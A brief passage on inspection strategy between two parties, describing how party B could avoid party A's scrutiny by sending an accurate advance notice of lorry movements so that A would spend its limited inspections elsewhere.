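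If B really were preparing an attack, it could avoid this attention by sending an accurate notice three days early. A's estimate would fall below 1%, its officers would check off the lorries as they left, and A would probably save its three inspections for elsewhere.
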